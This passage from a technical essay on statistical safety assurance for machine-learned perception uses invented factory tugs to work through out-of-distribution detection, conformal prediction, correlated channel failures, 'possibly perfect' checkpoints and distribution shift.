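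Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, attribute part of the problem to small weights in the trained network, which suppress information that could distinguish known from unknown classes. Their method uses the features from both before and after this suppression, and they report significantly better results than earlier methods on several network architectures. It can recover information that the network's last step discards, but presumably not information that the earlier layers never extracted. Training on more varied images makes such gaps less likely, although the National Academies report warns that no training set is certain to vary in every way that matters.

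### When detection can be learned

Developers have examples of familiar inputs but usually none of the unfamiliar ones they want to detect. Fang and Li (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They also identify practical situations in which learning is possible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detecting unfamiliar inputs may be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two kinds, and developers have no unfamiliar examples to help them choose.

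Detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable without this gap if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough.

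In both cases, the familiar inputs must lie within a region of known size for developers to know in advance how many examples will be enough. Otherwise, the error still falls as they collect more data, but no fixed number of examples is always enough.

For the tugs, it is hard to show that a gap exists. Nobody can measure the distance to objects that nobody has seen, and the gap has to exist in the quantities that the monitor measures. In those quantities, the person under the tarpaulin may be at zero distance from a covered pallet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that current methods may do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmark data have convenient properties, so a good score may not carry over to a factory.

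### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then 100,000 inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2 percent. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

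b · s / (b · s + (1 − b) · f)

where b is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags.

The same monitor looks much better in a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where 95 percent of its alarms are right. To make half of its alarms right in the factory, the team would have to reduce the false-flag rate from 5 percent to about 1 in 1,050 while still catching as many unfamiliar inputs.

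If the tug's monitor checks ten images a second and each alarm stops the tug, a 5 percent false-flag rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. The owner would have to either raise the alarm threshold, which would let more unfamiliar inputs through, or add a delay, which can be dangerous, as Uber's one-second delay shows.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a monitor's threshold so that its error rate has a known upper bound. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any network and doesn't require its confidence scores to be accurate. Vladimir Vovk and others developed the method from the late 1990s. In the most common version, the team proceeds as follows:

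1. Collect n labelled calibration cases that the developers didn't use for training.
2. Give each case a score that is higher the worse the network's output fits the right answer.
3. Choose the permitted error rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the kth smallest calibration score as the threshold q. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at most q.

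The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, if there are no ties. The chance that it is among the k smallest, and so no higher than q, is

k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only increase this chance. The threshold exists only if k is no larger than n, which requires

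n ≥ 1/α − 1

For 99.99 percent coverage, α is 0.0001 and the team needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. If it has exactly 9,999, q is the highest score in the set. With fewer cases, no finite threshold can guarantee that coverage, so the method has to include every possible answer.

For the tugs, each calibration case would be an encounter with a person. Its score could be 1 minus the highest confidence the detector gave that person before the deadline for reporting them. The tug would then treat anything with a confidence of at least 1 − q as a person. Conformal prediction limits misses but not false alarms, so if the detector gave one person in the calibration set a confidence of only 0.02, the tug would have to stop for every shadow the detector gave a confidence of 0.02 or more.

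The guarantee from 9,999 calibration cases is weaker than the upper confidence limit from 29,956 clean demands, although both concern a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 99.99 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, and the one set it has may give a threshold that is too lenient. With 9,999 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. To reduce that chance to 5 percent with the highest score as the threshold, the team needs 29,956 cases, the same number as for the confidence limit.

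Coverage is also an average over inputs. If 1 encounter in 2,000 is with a crouching person, the tug could miss 20 percent of crouching people and still have 99.99 percent coverage overall, provided it missed nobody else. The team could calibrate a separate threshold for crouching people, but it would need 9,999 encounters with them, which would take about 20 million encounters in total. The team would also have to know in advance that crouching people need their own threshold.

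Exchangeability fails if conditions change after calibration. New lighting, a different camera or a new uniform could each make the threshold wrong, although some methods reweight the calibration cases to allow for certain shifts. Repeated images of the same few people can also break exchangeability.

The same technique can set the threshold of a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Calibrating on familiar inputs keeps the average false-flag rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5 percent. It doesn't guarantee what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because those inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases.

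### Evidence for a learned monitor

An assurance case gives a monitor credit when it claims a lower failure probability because of the monitor. To justify that claim, the tug team has to show how often the monitor catches the detector's misses in the factory, and that it catches them early enough for the tug to stop. A high score on a benchmark of unfamiliar images doesn't show either.

This evidence is hard to get because a good detector rarely fails. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor catches at least 90 percent of the detector's misses, the team needs 29 independent misses, all caught by the monitor. If the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, collecting them would take about 290,000 encounters, or 290 years for the hypothetical fleet. Staged or simulated encounters could supply misses much faster, but the team would have to show that those misses resemble the ones that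 occur in operation.

The team also has to measure false alarms during normal operation and compare the monitor with one that rejects images at random at the same rate. The team has to freeze the monitor and the detector together. Retraining the detector changes its internal values, so the team would have to refit and retest any monitor that uses them.

A learned monitor can be useful even when the safety case gives it no credit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants place a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the assured shutdown system. The limitation system corrects many problems before a shutdown is needed, but the safety claim depends on the shutdown system. They propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a learned safety system reduces how often the conventional emergency brake has to act. On the tug, a learned monitor could reduce the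 speed whenever the camera image looks unfamiliar. The designers would still set the laser brake's threshold for full speed, in case the monitor raises no alarm.

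## Combining the component's limit with the checkpoint

The tug's owner wants to know how often a tug will hit somebody, which depends on the detector and the laser brake together. Leaving aside failures of the brakes themselves for now, a collision happens only if the detector misses a person and the checkpoint also fails to stop the tug in time. On a random demand, the probability of this is

P(collision) = P(detector misses) × P(checkpoint misses, given that the detector has missed)

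The last factor is the checkpoint's miss probability. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the checkpoint fails for 1 in 10 of those people, the collision probability is 1 in 10,000. The owner could then apply the target to the whole tug and accept a detector that misses ten times as many people as before.

### Failures on the same inputs

The equation is always true, but it is easy to put the wrong number into it. The checkpoint's miss rate over all encounters may be much lower than its miss rate in the encounters where the detector has failed. Suppose steam from a valve affects both the camera and the laser, and that within each row of this table the two fail independently:

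| Conditions | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Checkpoint misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Steam | 1% | 9% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Overall | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,230 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates of the detector and the checkpoint gives a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, but the true probability is 81 times that. Nine tenths of the people the detector misses are standing in steam, where the laser hardly works, so the checkpoint fails to catch 81 percent of all the people the detector misses.

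*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the joint failure probability of two fallible channels as the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty functions. A difficulty function gives the chance of failure on each particular demand, and the covariance measures how far the two functions rise and fall together. In the steam example the covariance is 0.0008, nearly the whole collision probability. The covariance can also be negative, in which case the simple product overstates the risk. This could happen if darkness were the main cause of detector misses, because a camera works badly in the dark and a laser doesn't. But assessors seldom know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

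### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known evidence on shared failures comes from conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that versions written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

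Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

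Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these, eight versions failed at once.

One pair of versions, written at different universities, failed 2,297 and 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. The version with 2,297 failures was wrong on only 0.2 percent of all inputs, but on 35 percent of the inputs where the other version failed.

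Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The most experienced real-time programmer's version still shared several faults with other versions. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that the method doesn't work.

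Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that voting among three of the versions still brought considerable benefits on average. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's estimate from the same data that three voting versions were five to nine times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been roughly 600. An assessor can therefore expect some benefit from a second channel but can't calculate it from the channels' separate failure rates.

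The same caution applies to a detector and a learned monitor trained on similar images, which may well miss the same people. Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. The versions may still fail on the same inputs, especially if one model writes them all.

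Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate how much a system's estimated failure probability can depend on assuming that its components fail independently. Suppose a system takes a majority vote among three versions of a program, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 93 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing can't easily settle the matter, because it would have to show that no pair of versions fails together more often than the whole system is allowed to fail, which takes about as much testing as measuring the system directly.

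### What the tug team would have to test

Suppose the team wants to show that the collision probability is at most 1 in 10,000 by showing upper limits of 1 in 1,000 for the detector and 1 in 10 for the checkpoint. If each limit has a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, the team can have 95 percent confidence in the product of the two limits.

By the zero-failure formula, the detector then needs about 3,690 encounters without a miss, and the checkpoint has to catch all of 36 detector misses. The fleet would have 3,690 encounters in less than four years, whereas the 29,956 in the original test would take 30 years.

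But 3,690 demands without a miss give the team no misses on which to test the checkpoint. If the detector's true miss rate is 1 person in 1,000, the team needs about 36,000 encounters to collect 36 misses. By then it no longer needs to multiply the two limits, because recordings of 29,956 encounters in which the detector and the checkpoint never failed together would show directly that the pair meets the target, however many people the detector missed on its own.

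The team could provoke misses instead, for example by covering the camera lens or forcing the detector's output to "clear". It could run 36 such trials in a day, but the misses may not resemble natural ones. In the steam example, a team that covers the lens in clear air has a 96 percent chance of seeing the tug stop all 36 times. The team would then claim a collision probability of at most 1 in 10,000, when the true probability is 1 in 1,230.

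A better plan is to stage separate trials in each condition known to trouble the detector, such as steam, dim light and blind corners, and require 36 successes out of 36 in each. The checkpoint would almost certainly fail the trials in steam. This plan covers the listed conditions, but the detector's natural misses may come from others.

### A checkpoint that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the conditional miss probability by asking whether the checkpoint is free of faults. Littlewood met the problem in the early 1990s while helping to assess the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. Its software-based primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Someone might plausibly claim this of the hard-wired secondary system because it was so simple.

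They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of this, so the assessor gives a probability that the channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. For the tug, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the checkpoint is perfect, it stops the tug whenever the detector misses somebody. A collision therefore requires both a detector miss and an imperfect checkpoint.
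2. Assume the worst about an imperfect checkpoint, which is that it fails every time the detector does.
3. Whether the checkpoint is perfect doesn't change from one encounter to the next. Knowing that it is imperfect therefore tells the assessor nothing about whether the detector will miss this particular person, so the two probabilities multiply.

This gives

P(collision) ≤ P(detector misses) × P(checkpoint is imperfect)

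If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and there is a 5 percent chance that the checkpoint is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the permitted probability.

Multiplying two channels' failure rates is unreliable because a hard demand can make both channels fail. Here, though, the second number is not a failure rate and is the same for every demand. There is also no need to estimate how often the channels fail together, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect checkpoint gives no protection.

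The 1 in 20,000 figure is an average of two very different cases. The checkpoint has a 95 percent chance of being perfect, in which case these collisions never happen, and a 5 percent chance of being imperfect, in which case the fleet could hit as many as ten people in ten years. The owner should know about the second case, which can't be seen from the average alone.

Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to systems that act continuously. They multiply the main channel's failure rate per hour by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the main channel misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and the simple channel has a 5 percent chance of being imperfect, the system misses a deadline on average at most once in 20,000 hours.

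The 5 percent figure is the weak point. Evidence for it can include a very simple design, a formal proof that the program follows its specification, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for suitable software, but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. If the checkpoint fails even one test, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace it.

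*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of the probability that a program is imperfect. The probability can describe a population, such as the share of programs developed in the same way that turn out to be imperfect, or it can express an assessor's doubt that one specific program is perfect. For the tug's checkpoint it will mostly be the latter, because few comparable programs have a record long enough to be useful.

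### What "perfect" excludes

Perfection here concerns only the critical failures of a channel's design in a particular operating environment. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns to keep the model simple. They also do not call a monitored property perfect, because it is only a model of the outside world and relies on sensors that can be wrong. Such a property matches the real danger better on some demands than on others, so it has a reliability, like any other fallible part.

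For the tug, the claim therefore covers the braking program but not the physical premises of its guarantee. A flawless program can't stop for a person whom the laser doesn't detect. Let q be the chance that one of these premises fails, given that the detector has missed somebody. The bound becomes

P(collision) ≤ P(detector misses) × [P(program is imperfect) + q]

If q is 5 percent, the bound rises to the target of 1 in 10,000, leaving no margin. In the steam example q is about 81 percent, so even a perfect program would hardly help. The argument still depends on a conditional probability, which it had seemed to remove, although that probability now concerns only steam, floors and sensors. Keeping the tugs out of steamy aisles would be easier than showing that q is at most 5 percent with 97.5 percent confidence, for which the team would need 72 representative detector misses in which every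 premise held.

The failure probability of a mechanism that both channels share needs to be added separately. The tug uses the same brakes whether the detector or the laser calls for a stop. If the brakes fail on 1 in 50,000 stops, this adds 0.00002 to the collision probability, and improving either channel does not reduce that amount. Littlewood and Rushby include a term of this kind in their formula for monitored systems.

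Some checkpoints are imperfect but unlikely to fail often. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is negligibly small. If that probability is no more than 1 in 10 million, the two channels can't fail together more often than that, so adding 0.0000001 to the product is enough to allow for it. This extension doesn't apply to a guard that depends on learned perception, because nobody can plausibly claim that its failures are negligible.

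### When beliefs about the two numbers are related

The product rule holds when the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs can depend on each other. A detector miss during testing might suggest that the engineers misunderstood the factory, which would also make a mistake in the checkpoint more likely.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the engineers understood the factory well. If they did, the detector misses 5 people in 10,000 and the checkpoint has a 2 percent chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the figures are 55 in 10,000 and 32 percent. The weighted averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 5 percent, and their product is still 1 in 20,000. But multiplying the two figures within each case and then taking the weighted average gives about 1 in 5,400, which misses the target.

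Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two numbers should be related only through causes common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a shared part. They gather these into a single probability C and assume, very cautiously, that the system always fails if such a cause exists. The bound is then approximately

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(main channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

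Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the main channel and 1 in 100 for the simple one, which gives about 1 in 50,000. They take the value of C from British nuclear practice, where assessors accept no lower figure for common causes. With the same C, the tug's bound would be 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,700. But nuclear engineers have decades of experience searching for common causes, so the tug's owner would have to justify using the same value.

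Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative that makes no assumption about how the beliefs are related, in which the assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. For example, an assessor who is 95 percent sure that the main channel's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent sure that the simple channel's probability of imperfection is also below 1 in 10,000, can be 85 percent sure that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. The result is a level of confidence in a bound, not an average failure probability, so the assurance case must be able to use a claim in that form.

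### How retraining changes a checkpoint's usefulness

The share of a detector's misses that a checkpoint catches can change as the detector improves, because training may remove the misses that the checkpoint would have caught anyway. For this reason, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls the shortcut of measuring the share once and reusing it "illusory".

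Take a simpler version of the steam example, in which the laser brake always stops the tug in clear air and never does so in steam. For every 100,000 encounters, the results might be:

| Detector | Misses in clear air | Misses in steam | Share of misses caught | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| After one round of retraining | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| After another round | 10 | 15 | 40% | 15 |

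The first round makes the detector five times better but doesn't make the tug any safer. After the second round, the detector is still four times better than the original, but the tug hits 50 percent more people. A team that still assumed the checkpoint catches 90 percent of misses would expect only 2.5 collisions.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used laser data to brake before a collision. They saved the network at several stages of training, let each version drive until it crashed, and then replayed the same runs with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds. They had to replay the exact runs because an earlier false alarm would have slowed the car and might have removed the hazard.

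Further training of the network sometimes made the monitor less effective. It could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network's own driving safer. The simulation was primitive and the network only partly trained, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is in real vehicles. Developers who retrain a component should therefore test it again together with its monitor.

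A possibly perfect checkpoint is less vulnerable to retraining, because changing the detector can't put a fault into a separate braking program. The team would still have to measure the retrained detector's miss rate. It would also have to reconsider q, because the remaining misses may be concentrated in the conditions where the laser fails.

### The cost of needless interventions

Adding a checkpoint gives the system another way to act when it shouldn't. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, the total risk of a monitored system is

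(rate of undetected failures × their cost) + (rate of needless interventions × their cost)

The monitor reduces the risk from the component's failures but adds a risk of needless intervention. A monitor that never overlooks a danger may still intervene needlessly, so the assessor needs a separate probability of imperfection for each kind of failure. If a needless intervention is dangerous, the probability of imperfection for that kind of failure may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene by mistake.

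On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor made an emergency worse while working exactly as specified. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data system. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution in this case, because implausible data were poor evidence of a fault and a mistaken reset could do serious harm.

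Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could no longer send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, according to Littlewood and Rushby, who would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That could have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

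When a road vehicle brakes hard, the vehicle behind can hit it. Terrosi and colleagues left such crashes out of their simulation, but they point out that better training could make them more likely. A network might learn bold manoeuvres that would be safe if the monitor didn't brake partway through.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes reporting a monitor's safety benefit, the remaining hazards and the loss of performance as three separate measures. Suppose the tug's detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the checkpoint catches 90 percent of those misses. The checkpoint then reduces collisions from one a year to one in ten years. If it also stops a tug for a phantom object once every 28 hours of driving, a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a year will make about 360 needless stops a year.

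The safety calculation should also include those stops. If 1 in 3,000 of them injures somebody, perhaps because a forklift runs into the back of the tug, the stops cause 0.12 injuries a year, slightly more than the 0.1 remaining collisions. The checkpoint would still prevent far more harm than it caused, but the fleet would no longer meet a limit of one injury in ten years. This is a good reason to require two laser detections in a row and accept the longer braking threshold.

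## When the input distribution is unknown

Suppose the detector on the invented tugs misses 5 people in 100,000 by day and 50 in 100,000 at night. If a tenth of all encounters happen at night, it misses 9.5 people in 100,000 overall, which just meets the target of 10. The owner then adds a night shift, and half of all encounters now happen at night. The same detector now misses 27.5 people in 100,000, almost three times the target. The miss rate exceeds the target once more than about 11 percent of encounters happen at night.

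The factory's mix of encounters has changed since the testers sampled it, even if the original test was flawless. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that a learned component can have arbitrarily large error if it operates mostly on inputs that the training data covered poorly.

The laser brake's rule applies equally by day and at night, but nobody knows how often its physical premises will hold under new conditions.

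The team can preserve part of the detector's limit if it knows something about how the distribution has changed, but it needs more tests the less it knows.

### When no input becomes much more frequent

Let P be the tested profile and P′ the new one, and suppose that no demand is more than B times as frequent as before. The new failure probability is then

p′ = Σ P′(x) · F(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) · F(x) = B · p

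Multiplying an upper limit on p by B therefore gives an upper limit on p′. For the new night shift, B is 5 because the night share rises from 10 to 50 percent, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 2,000. If the team keeps testing in the old proportions, it needs about 150,000 clean demands instead of 30,000 to support the original target.

This is a worst case, in which all failures occur on the inputs whose frequency rose most. In the example, some misses happen by day, so the true failure probability rises by a factor of 2.9 rather than 5.

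In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) obtain the same factor for nuclear protection systems. These systems respond to several classes of incident, and engineers are often unsure how frequent each class is. Bishop and Povyakalo divide each class's share of operation by its share of the tests and multiply the limit by the largest ratio. In effect, this discards tests that don't fit the new profile. Of the tug team's 30,000 demands, 27,000 took place by day and 3,000 at night. Under the new profile, only 6,000 count, 3,000 of each kind.

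Rare classes cause the largest increases. In one of their examples, a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives a 95 percent limit of 1 in 1,000. One class then becomes more common than expected:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
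| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

Multiplying by 51 gives a limit of 51 in 1,000. An exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000, because even six clean tests are some evidence about class 3.

The remedy is to add tests for the classes that have few. With 300 more tests of class 3, the worst-case limit for a shift of this size falls to about 2.3 times the original. It falls no further because the shift could affect another class instead. With 300 more tests of every class (50 percent more in total), the original limit holds for any change in which no class's share of inputs grows by more than 10 percentage points.

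The tug team can use the same approach. If it knows that the night share will stay between 10 and 50 percent, it needs about 27,000 clean demands by day and 15,000 at night. The total is 42,000, compared with the 150,000 it would need if it collected them in the old proportions. But the calculation assumes that the tugs encounter the same mix of people at night as before. If the new night shift often repairs conveyors on hands and knees, that assumption fails, and the night class is too broad.

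### When only the total change has a limit

Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions by the total variation distance, written δ here. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the detector fails are such a set, so

p′ ≤ p + δ

A total variation distance of 0.001 between the old and new profiles raises a limit of 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. More testing on the old profile can't reduce this increase, because even a detector that never failed there could fail on 1 in 1,000 demands under the new one. This would happen if 1 encounter in 1,000 were now with a visitor in a reflective suit and the detector missed all such visitors. A harmless change, such as 0.1 percentage points more encounters in good light, has the same distance.

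The team would therefore have to show that the total variation distance is well below 1 in 10,000. Estimating just the share of encounters that happen at night, if it is near 10 percent, to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 350,000 encounters, and the total variation distance limits the change in probability for every possible set of camera images. For a target this strict, a limit on that distance is almost useless by itself.

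### Testing each condition to the full target

Engineers can sometimes list the conditions a system will meet without knowing how often each will occur. They can then test every condition to the full target. A detector that misses at most 1 person in 10,000 in each condition also misses at most 1 in 10,000 in any mixture of them, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. With ten conditions and 29,956 clean demands in each, the tug team needs about 300,000 demands in total.

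The team doesn't need to correct for running ten tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a wrong pass, if its only claim is that the detector meets the target in all ten conditions and it makes that claim only when all ten tests are clean. Suppose the detector doesn't meet the target in steam. The team can then make the false claim only if the steam test happens to be clean, which has a chance of at most 5 percent, and requiring the other nine tests to be clean can only reduce that chance. The choice among 20 versions of the detector did need a correction, because one lucky pass was enough for a bad detector to reach the factory.

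The team needs the correction if it looks at the results and then claims only the conditions that passed. For example, it could allow each condition a 0.5 percent chance of passing wrongly, which requires about 53,000 failure-free demands per condition.

Good detectors will also often fail the tests for the single claim. A detector that misses 1 person in 100,000 in every condition, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74 percent chance of passing each test but only a 5 percent chance of passing all ten. If the team plans longer tests that allow two misses per condition, this detector's chance of passing all ten rises to about 77 percent, but the tests then require about 630,000 demands in total.

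Partial knowledge of the shares greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Bishop and Povyakalo show that if no condition exceeds a known share of operation, the number of failure-free tests needed per condition falls in proportion to that share. If none of the tug's ten conditions can make up more than 20 percent of encounters, 6,000 failure-free tests in each are enough, or 60,000 in total.

The National Academies report proposes a similar goal for research on training. Developers would divide a task into scenarios and try to keep the risk tolerable across a range of scenario frequencies. The report warns that a single model built to withstand every change in those frequencies may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

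The list of conditions has to include every combination the tugs will meet. Ten features that can each be present or absent, such as darkness, steam and crouching, combine in 1,024 ways. Testing every combination to the full target would take about 31 million demands. The team could merge combinations on which it expects the component to perform similarly, but the claim would then depend on how often each combination occurs within its group.

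### Conditions that never appeared in the tests

ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that can arise without any malfunction, and it treats known and unknown scenarios separately. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities.

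Suppose nobody in a wheelchair appeared in the tug team's 30,000 representative encounters. If wheelchair users make up a share s of all encounters, the chance of meeting none is (1 − s)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives s of about 1 in 10,000. This is the zero-failure formula with "appears" in place of "fails". So a condition that the team named before the test and never saw could still be common enough to produce the entire target failure rate by itself, if the detector always fails in it.

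The ordinary confidence limit already allows for unseen conditions while the profile stays the same. If such conditions caused more than 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, the same 30,000 encounters would probably have included a miss. This no longer holds when the profile changes. If the factory hires somebody who uses a wheelchair, encounters with wheelchair users may rise from almost none to 1 percent of the total, and the team has no tests from which to calculate a limit for them.

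Unseen conditions together can make up a far larger share of encounters than any one of them. If 5,000 rare conditions each occur in 1 encounter in 100,000, together they make up 5 percent of encounters. After 30,000 encounters, about 74 percent of these conditions will not have appeared, so the next encounter has about a 3.7 percent chance of involving an unseen condition, 370 times the limit for a single named one. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most published results on unseen events concern this combined probability, which statisticians call the missing mass, and don't apply to the probability of each event.

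The usual estimate of the missing mass comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the German Enigma cipher. It is the number of conditions that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of tests n. To see why this works, let sᵢ be the share of condition i. The expected missing mass is

Σ sᵢ · (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of conditions that appear exactly once is Σ n · sᵢ · (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives

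Σ sᵢ · (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums are almost equal for large n. In the example, about 1,110 rare conditions would appear exactly once, and dividing that number by 30,000 gives the correct 3.7 percent.

The estimate isn't precise enough to support the tug target. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error lies between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 30,000 tests, this means a typical error of up to about 0.45 percentage points, or 45 times the target. Reducing the error to the target of 1 in 10,000 would take about 62 million tests. These figures are for the worst case, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution, so an assessor needs some assumption about how rare conditions are distributed.

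The result also depends on what counts as a condition. If the team labels only day and night, it will see both many times, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every camera image as a separate condition, each will appear once, and the estimate will be 100 percent. With a sensible list of poses, clothing, loads and lighting, 60 combinations might appear only once, giving an estimate of 0.2 percent. That is 20 times the failure target, but it isn't a failure probability, because the detector may handle most new combinations correctly.

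If there are very many rare conditions, developers may never finish finding them one by one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that developers might then be unable to afford to find enough unknown hazards to be confident, even if all the evidence about known hazards is favourable. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls uncertainty unmanageable when engineers lack basic knowledge of the relevant conditions. Calculating a probability requires knowing the range of possible outcomes, so a more precise calculation can't make up for conditions missing from the list.

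### Reweighting old tests

If the team knows the new shares, it can correct an old test instead of repeating it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this for collections of test cases that don't match the expected conditions of use. Each class's results are weighted by the ratio of its modelled share of operation to its share of the tests. Importance sampling uses the same formula, but there the mismatch comes from a plan to test hard cases, while here it comes from circumstances.

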